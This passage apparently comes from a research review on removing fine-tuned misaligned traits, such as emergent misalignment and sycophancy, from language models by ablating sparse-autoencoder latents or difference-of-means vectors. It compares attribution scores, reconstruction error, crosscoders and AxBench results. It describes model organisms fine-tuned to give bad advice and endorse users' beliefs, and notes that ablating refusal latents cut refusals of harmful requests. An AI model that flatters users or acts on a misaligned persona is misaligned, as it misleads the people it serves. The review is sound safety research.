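Zeroing every relevant latent requires finding them all first. An increase in a latent's activation is a poor guide to its effect, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate how ablating each latent would change the model's answer.

Take a misaligned answer that the model has written, and let L be the model's loss on it, which is higher when the answer is less likely. Let h be the activation at some token, h̄ the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ a latent's decoder direction. Mean ablation replaces the component h·dᵢ with h̄·dᵢ, which changes it by (h̄ − h)·dᵢ. If g is the gradient of L with respect to h, a small change in that component changes L by about g·dᵢ times as much. The estimated effect of the ablation is therefore

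ΔL ≈ −(g·dᵢ)((h − h̄)·dᵢ)

A high attribution score means that removing the latent's direction should make the misaligned answer less likely. For example, if g·dᵢ is −0.2 and the component along dᵢ is 6 against an average of 1, the score is 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1. Measuring the effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents, but estimating it takes only one gradient per token for all of them.

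The score is an average over tokens. To isolate the trait, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compute it for a misaligned answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, subtract, and average the differences over many pairs. Both answers come from the same model, so the method doesn't require an earlier version of the model for comparison.

They tested it on a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 whose activation differed most between this model and an aligned one. They then steered with each latent, subtracting it from the misaligned model or adding it to the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The attribution list contained more latents that could change the misalignment rate in either direction, and its average effect was larger. The same was true for a second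 model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, with 148 pairs. (One "provocative" latent came first by attribution in both.)

This is good evidence for using attribution to draw up a shortlist. It is only indirect evidence about ablation, because the score estimates the effect of an ablation but the test used steering. Guo and colleagues provide some further support, since they found that gradients are a good guide to the sign of real ablation effects.

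Attribution can still fail when the gradient changes between the component's current value and its ablated value. If misaligned answers stop becoming more likely once the component passes 4, the gradient at 6 is close to zero and so is the score, even though ablating the component to 1 might stop the behaviour. Threshold effects, which Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent may have, could cause this error.

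Because the formula ignores the encoder, it also assigns credit to inactive latents. In the two-latent example, an activation of 2d₂ has a component of 1 along d₁. If only the component along d₂ affects the answer and the average activation is zero, latent 1 still gets a quarter of latent 2's score. This helps in finding all the pieces of a split trait. But the scores count the overlap twice, so their sum overstates the effect of zeroing the latents together.

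### How many latents to remove

The number of latents involved varies a lot across experiments on open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on bad medical, legal or security advice. They compared each with a version trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would mostly cancel. Only 7 to 27% of latents shifted at all in average activation, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. Even 7% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents is about 9,000, so thousands of latents each account for a small part of the shift.

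Most of the 200 latents whose activation rose most had no obvious connection to alignment, and many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues read the descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model, including some that fine-tuning had suppressed. When they steered the aligned models with these candidates, 20% of the candidates caused misalignment, or about six per model on average. A latent's rank by activation shift did not predict its effect, but its description was more useful. In the three models where chosen latents were compared with random ones from the same top 200, the highest misalignment rate that kept the text coherent averaged 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen latents and at most 0.2% for the random ones.

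Sometimes one latent was enough to suppress the trait. Subtracting a Gemma 2 latent associated with megalomaniac declarations reduced misalignment from 17–28% to about 1% in all three domains. The trait could still have had more than one latent, because subtracting one latent's direction also affects directions that overlap with it. In the two-latent example, subtracting 2d₁ from an activation of 2d₂ halves its component along d₂, while zeroing latent 1 would do nothing. Vetter and colleagues also found that how strongly a latent causes misalignment doesn't predict how well subtracting it works, so latents chosen by steering an aligned model may be the wrong ones for repairing a misaligned model.

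Work on other behaviours often uses far more latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested ordinary ranking methods with the top 100 to 1,500 latents, in steps of 100. The tasks included changing a text's sentiment and making it less toxic, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. Success generally rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. Another test combined the top 50 latents with 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and some of these sets worked better than the top 100.

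One proposed explanation is feature splitting, which can leave one piece of a concept high in the ranking and a similar piece far below it. The proposed remedy adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to weaker resemblance. The gains were modest. The largest, on toxicity in Llama-2-7B, raised success from 80.8% to 85.3%, while the same ranking method barely improved on Gemma. None of these behaviours came from fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about how many latents a fine-tuned trait needs. But they do suggest that a latent similar to the top-ranked one is often a better choice than the next one in the ranking.

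Some useful latents may not differ in activation at all. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose latents in Llama-3.1-8B by how a small push would shift the model's overall pattern of activity from the one for harmful answers towards the one for harmless answers. Many of the chosen latents were about equally likely to be active in both sets. Four of the top ten responded to obviously relevant text, such as the opening of a refusal, and the other six mostly to phrases that manage a conversation, such as "It's important". Adding a vector built from the chosen latents made answers to jailbreak prompts safer. Ranking latents by activation change would tend to miss ones like these, although it isn't clear that ablating them would have any effect.

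### Taking a mean vector apart

Some researchers start from a difference-of-means vector and look for the latents that make it up. The simplest method is to rank latents by the cosine between their decoder directions and the vector, as the partial replication on Llama and Qwen did to get its top 200. But this ignores whether a latent is ever active. In the two-latent example, d₁ and d₂ each have a cosine of 0.866 with v. A third latent pointing exactly along v would rank first with a cosine of 1, even if it never activated in any example.

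The other obvious method is to run the vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that this can be badly misleading. They computed a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 340 pairs of prompts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The encoder gave its highest value, 95.04, to latent 4888. When they encoded a vector of zeros instead, latent 4888 again had the highest value, 89.06, and four of the top five latents were the same.

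The encoder's offsets produce these values. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along latent 4888's direction whatever the text is about, and the encoder adds 86.20 to cancel it. Both sides of a contrast have this component, so subtracting one from the other removes it, but the encoder still adds 86.20 to the difference vector's projection. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because no multiple of it contains the missing component.

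A second problem is that a difference vector can have negative coefficients, which an SAE's activations can't represent. Among latents that were active on either side of the corrigibility contrast, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. The encoder sets these to zero, as it would irrelevant latents. It can also activate the wrong latent. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the vector points away from its direction. That direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of latent 3517, so the vector points towards latent 3517 and the encoder activates it, even though it was rarely active on either side.

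Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations on each side first and then subtracting, which gives each latent's weight Δzᵢ in the mean vector. The encoder then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative, but the SAE's errors enter twice. Mayne and colleagues did not test this method, though the comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Vetter and colleagues already follow the same order.

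An "evil" persona vector probably includes coefficients for kindness or refusal latents that were more active under the ethical system prompt. Such latents matter for fine-tuned traits too. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training suppressed latents for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Adding such latents back could reduce misalignment about as well as subtracting harmful ones.

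Zeroing can't repair the part of a trait that comes from suppressed latents, because it can only lower a latent's activation. To repair that part, the experimenter would have to set those latents to their average values in the original model. Projecting out the difference-of-means vector v acts on both parts at once, because it removes the component along v whether it came from more cruelty or less kindness.

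### Training the dictionary again

Training an SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents had a match in the other run. Small dictionaries are much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an SAE with 15 latents matched across seeds 93.3% of the time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% in those of 4,096 and 54.5% in those of 32,768, although the largest also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once.

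When some latents fail to reappear in a new SAE training run, which ones are missing matters more than how many. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Removing a given number of stable latents damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. This is mildly reassuring, since a latent that strongly affects a trait is more likely to be stable.

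Unstable latents are also less arbitrary than they look. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run together occupied much the same region of activation space as those from another. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane each time but divided it differently, so a latent in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

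The two latents in the earlier example span a plane. A second SAE might divide that plane along other directions, and zeroing its nearest equivalent of latent 1 could remove the trait from a different set of answers. Removing everything in the plane would give the same result with either SAE. The subspace spanned by several related latents may therefore be a more repeatable target than any one of them, though removing it will probably have more side effects.

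Ablating two latents that point the same way can have different effects, because the latents can be active in different places. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from an autoencoder trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. Li counted an ablation as carrying over if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

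In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes were not due to chance. The 70% came from a dictionary of 3,072 latents at a DINOv2 layer, and doubling the dictionary size at the same layer reduced the share to 41%.

Li's measure shows how loose the usual standard for a match is. Applied at the edited layer, it gives an error of

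1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if two latents are active at the same tokens and equally strongly (ρ = r = 1), the error falls to a quarter only when c reaches 0.875. A pair with a cosine of 0.7, which Gerasimov and colleagues would count as a match, has an error of 0.6. The share of latents whose ablations carry over could thus be well below the share that match. Whether language models show the same gap is an open question, since their latents respond to tokens of text and not patches of an image.

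If the second SAE had split the first one's latents, several of its latents together should have reproduced ablations that a single match couldn't. Li tested this with combinations of up to eight latents and with a weighted sum of the whole dictionary. In the setting with 3,072 latents, 1,790 of 2,560 tests passed with a single match, 1,795 with the combinations, and 1,852 with the weighted sum, so splitting explains few of the failures there. For a fine-tuned trait, an experimenter could repeat the ablation with a second SAE and check whether the same answers change, because two ablations can each halve the misalignment rate by correcting different halves of the misaligned answers.

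## What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Zeroing every relevant latent can still leave the trait in place, because the reconstruction error ε remains in the activation and can still affect later layers. If part of the trait lies in ε, no choice of latents will remove that part.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well and still miss the shift that a fine-tuned trait adds to them. Suppose activations have length 100 and reconstruction errors have length 10. The error's squared length is 100 out of 10,000, so the SAE explains 99% of the activations' squared length. If the trait shifts the activations by a vector of length 5, the shift's squared length is only 25, so all of it could lie in the error. Training makes this fairly likely for small shifts, because a latent for a rare, short direction improves the reconstruction very little and still incurs the sparsity penalty.

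Perhaps more often, the dictionary captures only part of the shift. For example, if the shift is (3, 4) and the dictionary represents only the first coordinate, removing the latent leaves (0, 4), which has 16 of the original 25 units of squared length, or 64%.

An experimenter can check for this with the examples used to compute the difference of means. If Δε is the average difference in the error between the two sets, the share of the shift that the dictionary misses is

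(Δε·v) / |v|²

which is again 64% in the example. This is much more informative than the overall score, which varies greatly between models anyway. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that a public SAE leaves 1.1% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 3 1B, while one for Gemma 2 2B leaves 26.7%.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The error is far from random noise, which would have about the same average with and without the trait and so leave Δε close to zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from activations to errors for public SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out activations, the map predicted 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar fit predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

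Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. The reconstructions from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs are also about 10% shorter than the activations, and a linear map could easily predict the resulting error. But if shortening alone explained the predicted errors, they would point in nearly the same direction as the activations, and their cosine similarity with the activations was only about 0.5.

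If the same linear fit for the reconstruction error, ε ≈ Bh + c, holds on both the trait examples and the rest, subtracting the averages gives Δε ≈ Bv, where v is the difference-of-means vector. How much of a trait ends up in the error then depends on how much of v lies in the neglected subspaces.

In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable part of the error, but the remainder stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. New SAEs trained on each part of the error left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the remainder, and latents from the remainder were slightly less interpretable. These differences are small, so I would treat the division as one of degree. Restoring either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size,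 so both parts affect the model.

### Harmful intent after reconstruction

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs preserve information about something closer to a trait. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks not seen in training. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on these new datasets, with an AUROC of 0.999.

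The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe.

Feature splitting could explain those results, but it can't explain what happened when the team trained probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which includes every latent. AUROC fell by 0.0018 on held-out prompts from the original distribution and by 0.048 on the new data. With the chat-trained SAE, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. Some of what the successful probe relied on must therefore have been in the reconstruction error. An experimenter who checked the reconstruction only on prompts from the original distribution would hardly have noticed the loss.

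Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority after this result and several similar ones from other groups. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), for example, found that simple baselines could match SAE probes even on tasks where SAEs had looked promising. Smith's team still found SAEs useful for exploration. They used one latent to discover that only the harmless half of their data contained questions, a difference that a probe could have used as a shortcut.

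The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that probes on a few latents don't test whether an SAE's decomposition is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, since the concept to be detected could depend on many latents. This is a fair criticism of the 20-latent probe. It has much less force against the probe on the whole reconstruction, because with a perfect reconstruction that probe would have received exactly the same input as the successful one. (Marks himself counts poor reconstruction as a legitimate complaint about SAEs.)

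The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error isn't necessarily the best one for ablation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B on three simple behaviours, such as copying. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to −0.01) with mistakes about the sign of the latents' joint effects. For a trait, it matters which directions are missing, and reconstruction error doesn't show this because it averages over all directions.

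### Removing a latent with and without the error

There are three common ways to remove a latent, and they treat the error differently. An experimenter can zero the latent, decode the rest and substitute the result for the activation, which discards ε. Or the experimenter can add only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation:

h ← h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here z′ is the edited list of latent activations and Dec is the decoder. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses this form in models that control robots, because it preserves whatever the SAE does not capture. When only one latent is zeroed, the edit reduces to subtracting zᵢdᵢ. Projecting out the decoder direction dᵢ requires no reconstruction.

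Take the shift (3, 4) again, and suppose that the latent for the first coordinate undershoots slightly, contributing 2.5 where the true value is 3. The edits then have these effects:

| Edit | Trait shift left | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the edited reconstruction | (0, 0) | All the rest of the error |
| Subtract the latent's contribution | (0.5, 4) | Nothing |
| Project out the decoder direction | (0, 4) | Anything else along that direction |

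Substitution seems to work best, but most of the shift disappeared because the dictionary didn't represent it. That part would have disappeared even if the experimenter had zeroed no latents. The right baseline is therefore the fine-tuned model with the *unedited* reconstruction substituted in. In this example, that baseline already reduces the shift to (2.5, 0), and only the drop from there to zero is due to zeroing the latent.

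*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) is a good example of how to report reconstruction error. The model estimates the direction of incoming particles. Replacing its activations with their reconstructions moved its estimates by 0.65° on average, while replacing them with the average activation moved the estimates by 56°. When the researchers later ablated a latent and saw no effect, they could therefore rule out poor reconstruction as the cause.

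For language models, researchers usually report how much the substitution increases the loss on ordinary text. They often make the result look better than it is by comparing this increase with the one caused by setting the activations to zero, which practically stops the model from working. In one test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, substituting reconstructions at a middle layer raised the loss from 1.70 to 1.78, and setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37, so the SAE was said to recover 99% of the loss. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduces the increase from substitution by 20 to 50% by training the SAE, over its last 25 million tokens, to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. The unedited baseline is still necessary with this method.

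When the experimenter instead subtracts the latent's contribution, the baseline is the fine-tuned model, because an edit that changes no latents leaves the activation unchanged. If the subtraction reduces the trait and zeroing other, equally active latents does not, the result is easy to interpret. If the trait persists, the result is ambiguous, because the trait may not involve the latent or may remain in the reconstruction error.

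Projection can be compared with the same unedited model, but it needs control directions that the model uses. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found SAE errors more harmful than random perturbations of the same length. In later work by others, this gap disappeared when the perturbations followed the difference between two of the model's own activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses 64 such differences as controls, taken between activations at random token positions. These controls were still imperfect, because fine-tuning had changed Gemma 3 1B so much that restoring the original model's value along almost any direction was disruptive.

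### Using the original model's dictionary

Another problem is that researchers studying fine-tuned traits often train the SAE on the original model and then apply it to the fine-tuned one, so the dictionary's training data lacks any direction that fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues chose this setup because they hypothesised that the representations that matter for generalisation form during pre-training. Their steering experiments never replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions, so they avoided the damage that this causes. But their search could only find directions that the dictionary contained.

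The penalty on latents in *BLOCK-EM* also relies on a frozen SAE trained on a reference model. It can only restrain changes that alter the penalised latents' values. Fine-tuning could therefore build the trait in other latents or in the SAE's reconstruction error, which may help explain why misalignment returned with longer training.

The evidence that SAEs transfer from base models to chat models is fairly encouraging. For Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model raised the chat model's loss to 1.80, only slightly more than the 1.78 from an SAE trained on the chat model itself, though it explained less of the variance (60.9% against 69.2%). These figures exclude the under 1% of activations with unusually large norms, which the base SAE reconstructed badly. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, apparently because chat training had changed that model's weights by an unusual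 amount. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found that pruning Gemma 2 2B by deleting the half of its weights with the smallest magnitude doubled the unexplained variance from 26.7% to 53.3%.

Yet good average transfer is weak evidence that the SAE captures the trait, because a new direction of length 5 barely changes the score for activations of length 100. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that, because the SAE is frozen, any change in its latents reflects a shift in the model's representations. This is reasonable, but the representations can also shift without much change in the latents if the shift falls into the SAE's error, so a frozen SAE may understate what fine-tuning did.

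Training the SAE further on the fine-tuned model should reduce the error. For Mistral, 5 million tokens of extra training produced a dictionary comparable to one trained from scratch on 800 million. But reducing the error won't necessarily make the latents more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than those trained on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting AI-generated text.

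### Dictionaries for two models at once

A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one activation value fⱼ for each latent, but each latent has two decoder directions:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ(base) + b(base)

h_tuned ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ(tuned) + b(tuned)

If a crosscoder latent's direction for the base model has almost no length, the latent seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model and is an obvious candidate for ablation. But crosscoders have reconstruction errors too. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version explained 77% of the variance.

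Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many of these apparently new latents are artefacts of the training penalty. With the original penalty, each active latent costs

fⱼ(|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(tuned)|)

If a concept is weaker in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, which leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. The team calls this complete shrinkage. The penalty can also split a shared concept into one latent for each model. A shared latent with activation 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two separate latents with the same activation, each with one direction of length 1 and one of length zero, have a penalty of 1 each. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent.

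To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new latent and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They distinguish the two artefacts by applying the test separately to the base model's error and to its reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 latents that the original crosscoder classed as new in Gemma 2 2B's chat version failed the test.

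To fix this, the team limited the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. Splitting a shared concept into two latents then uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one, and no penalty pushes short directions to zero. With this change, most of the latents classed as new were specific to the chat model, including several for refusing different kinds of request.

Even with better latents, the reconstruction error still contained much of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added what the crosscoder represented as the difference between the models, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions across whole responses. Transferring the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. The two percentages can add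 up to more than 100% because the effects overlap. On the first few tokens of a response, the latents closed 78% of the gap and the error closed much less.

This is the most direct evidence that a dictionary can miss changes made by fine-tuning. Ablating every latent specific to the chat model would leave much of the chat behaviour intact, especially later in each answer. However, chat training is much broader than a single trait, and the experiment covers only one middle layer of a small model.

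A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that fine-tuning made active in new contexts. The latent for a trait like the toxic persona, which seems to exist before fine-tuning, could therefore easily end up in the shared group, where someone looking only for new latents would miss it.

Some researchers therefore train an SAE directly on the difference, h_tuned − h_base, so that the whole dictionary describes what changed. On the same pair of Gemma models, adding the reconstructed difference to the base activations closed 88% of the behavioural gap, while adding only the reconstruction error closed 30%. An SAE trained on the chat model explained more variance (91% against 82%) but captured less of the behavioural difference. Some of the variance the difference SAE missed was probably irrelevant to behaviour.

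This looks like the best dictionary so far for finding a fine-tuned trait. It is slightly awkward as an ablation target because each latent describes a change between the original and fine-tuned models, so the experimenter has to run both to compute the latent's activation. Removing the latent restores part of the original model's activation. The dictionary won't contain anything that fine-tuning left unchanged, even if the trait also depends on it.

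### What the mean includes

The difference of means avoids the reconstruction problem because it is computed directly from the activations. It includes Δε along with the differences in all the latents. In the earlier example, v is the full (3, 4), and projecting it out removes the whole shift even if no latent represents the second coordinate.

This holds only for the average, because parts of the error that vary between trait examples and cancel out don't appear in v. Also, v may be a poor estimate of the trait. Its quality depends heavily on which tokens the experimenter averages over, as Ye and colleagues found with steering.

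Still, average activation differences alone can reveal a surprising amount about a model's fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including ones with false beliefs, emergent misalignment or a fondness for cats. The researchers gave a GPT-5 agent the words associated with each model's average differences on ordinary text, along with some text generated by steering with those differences, and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning.

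An agent that saw activation differences and could ask each model five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without any questions, it still did so in 82%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but saw no activation differences did so in 39%. The first agent described the purpose fairly precisely in only 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

For the misaligned models, though, just naming the topic of the training data counted as a success, so the 91% partly measures how visible the topic was. From the differences alone, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

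The method also depends on narrow training. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and when the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale. To find a trait acquired in broad training, a developer would probably have to average over examples that bring it out, and would first need to know or guess what the trait was.

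## Which ablation removes the trait with less damage

A difference-of-means vector includes everything that changed on average, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may miss part of the trait. Ablating the vector should therefore remove more of the trait and do more damage than ablating latents. That doesn't settle which target is better, because an experimenter can reduce the damage from any ablation by weakening it.

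### Matching the two ablations

A fair comparison matches the two ablations on how much of the trait they remove. If m₀ is the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate and m is the rate after the ablation, the share removed is

R = 1 − m/m₀

Projection normally has no strength setting, but it is easy to add one:

h ← h − λ(h·u)u

Setting λ = 1 gives full projection, and λ = 0 changes nothing. The experimenter can scale down each latent's contribution in the same way or vary the number of latents set to zero. Running both ablations at several settings gives two curves of damage against R. The better target is the one whose ablation does less damage at the required R.

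Comparing the two ablations at one setting each can give the wrong answer, because damage may grow faster than R as λ increases. Suppose full projection removes 80% of the misalignment and adds 6 points of incoherence, while zeroing a latent removes 30% and adds 1 point. At these settings, the latent does less than half as much damage per point removed. But if R is proportional to λ and damage is proportional to λ², as the squared length of the edit is, then projection at λ = 0.375 also removes 30% and adds only about 0.8 points.

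Coherence is the usual measure of damage, but the fine-tuned model is a poor baseline for it. In Nadaf's experiments, mean coherence was 85.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 96.3 when the persona subspace was projected out during training, presumably because bad answers also tend to be less coherent. An ablation could therefore damage the model somewhat and still raise its coherence score. Comparing the ablated model with the original model as well would help to reveal such damage.

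Damage also includes losing the narrow task that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. For example, if a developer trains a model to write code in a certain style and the model picks up a bad trait, an ablation that also removes the style does damage. In most model organisms the narrow task is giving bad advice, which nobody needs to preserve, but an ablation that stops the broad trait and leaves the bad advice intact is clearly specific.

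Unrelated abilities need more than a general-knowledge test, and Tang and colleagues recommend running several safety benchmarks.

An experimenter can also hold damage equal and compare how much of the trait is left. Wang and colleagues did this by choosing the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This is a sensible way to rank latents, but a developer probably couldn't release a model that gives incoherent answers 10% of the time, and the best latent under a 10% limit may not be the best under a 1% limit.

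A comparison of the two targets should also use the same labelled examples and the same choice of layers for each, and test both on fresh prompts. Otherwise it partly measures how much effort went into finding each target.

### The few direct comparisons

No published study seems to have compared the two ablations on a fine-tuned trait. Wang and colleagues steered but did not ablate, Drake and Eberstadt ablated only a difference of means, and the partial replication on Llama and Qwen ablated only latents.

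*BLOCK-EM* came close to making this comparison. As a baseline for their own method, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to suppress misalignment in finished models by steering, once with SAE latents and once with the direction of a linear probe. They report results only for the better of the two. Both attempts also used steering rather than ablation, and a probe's direction isn't a difference of means.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) compares persona vectors, which act on the residual stream, with directions built from SAE latents. But it compares them for steering, and the results could differ for ablation.

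Researchers studying refusal have ablated both kinds of target, but not in the same model. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), ablating 250 latents in Gemma-2-9B cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%, while ablating random latents had no effect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablating a difference-of-means refusal direction generally lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests. The two studies measured different side effects, so they don't establish that latents are more specific, though the results are what one would expect if they were. It is also unknown how ablating the 250 latents would compare with a projection weak enough to leave 55% of refusals in place.

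### AxBench

The largest head-to-head test of the two kinds of direction is the steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector from 72 responses that expressed it and 72 that didn't. Each concept came from the automatically written label of an SAE latent, and the SAE method used that latent without any examples.

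The difference of means detected the concept in new text with an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for the SAE latents. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent that best separated the two groups, the latents' average rose to 0.917. About nine-tenths of the gap therefore came from the choice of latent rather than from a general weakness of SAE latents as detectors.

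For steering, they added each direction at 14 strengths while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Ablating the difference-of-means vector scored 0.239 on average, and ablating the latents scored 0.165. The difference-of-means ablation scored higher in 58.7% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. Choosing latents with the labelled examples didn't help this time (0.157).

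Both scores are very low. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least three-quarters of the answers got a zero on at least one criterion. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues also trained one vector per concept to both detect and produce it, and these vectors averaged 0.543. They are better directions than either target, but they also need labelled examples.

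For each concept and method, AxBench picks the steering strength with the best overall score on half the instructions and tests it on the other half, so it doesn't compare the methods at equal effect. A method can score higher either by including the concept more often or by doing less damage. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. At the earlier layers, raising the strength too far also weakened the concept.

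The benchmark also tests adding concepts to models that lack them, whereas ablation removes an existing disposition. Many of its concepts concern particular words, because automatic labels tend to miss anything more abstract, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the latents' results. AxBench is therefore weak evidence of how well either target would remove sycophancy. It is still evidence against assuming that a latent is a cleaner direction than a difference-of-means vector just because it came from a dictionary.

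### Choosing better latents

Most researchers who later replied to AxBench argue that it used the wrong latents. Arad and colleagues filtered latents by output score, and those that remained beat the published scores for the difference of means. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead chose latents using labelled data. Their data came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their questions with topics such as baseball. They looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a given tag and on few others, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and tuned the steering strength for each pair.

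On several forums, these latents scored about as well as LoRA (fine-tuning with low-rank adapters) did in AxBench. LoRA scored about 0.6 there on this model, far above the difference of means. Discarding latents with low output scores made only a modest difference, so what activated a latent predicted its effect fairly well here. This is surprising because choosing latents by what they detected had not helped at all in AxBench.

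The results may differ because the concepts were chosen differently. AxBench fixes the concept and then tries to get the best result from each method. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the topics for which a good latent existed. These topics had simple names, which may be why prompting also scored better than it had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't compute a difference of means for the new topics. Their result shows that some latents steer very well, but someone with a misaligned model has to ablate the trait it has, even if the dictionary represents that trait poorly.

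They also describe steering with latents as "controlled" damage that makes the model less useful in production.

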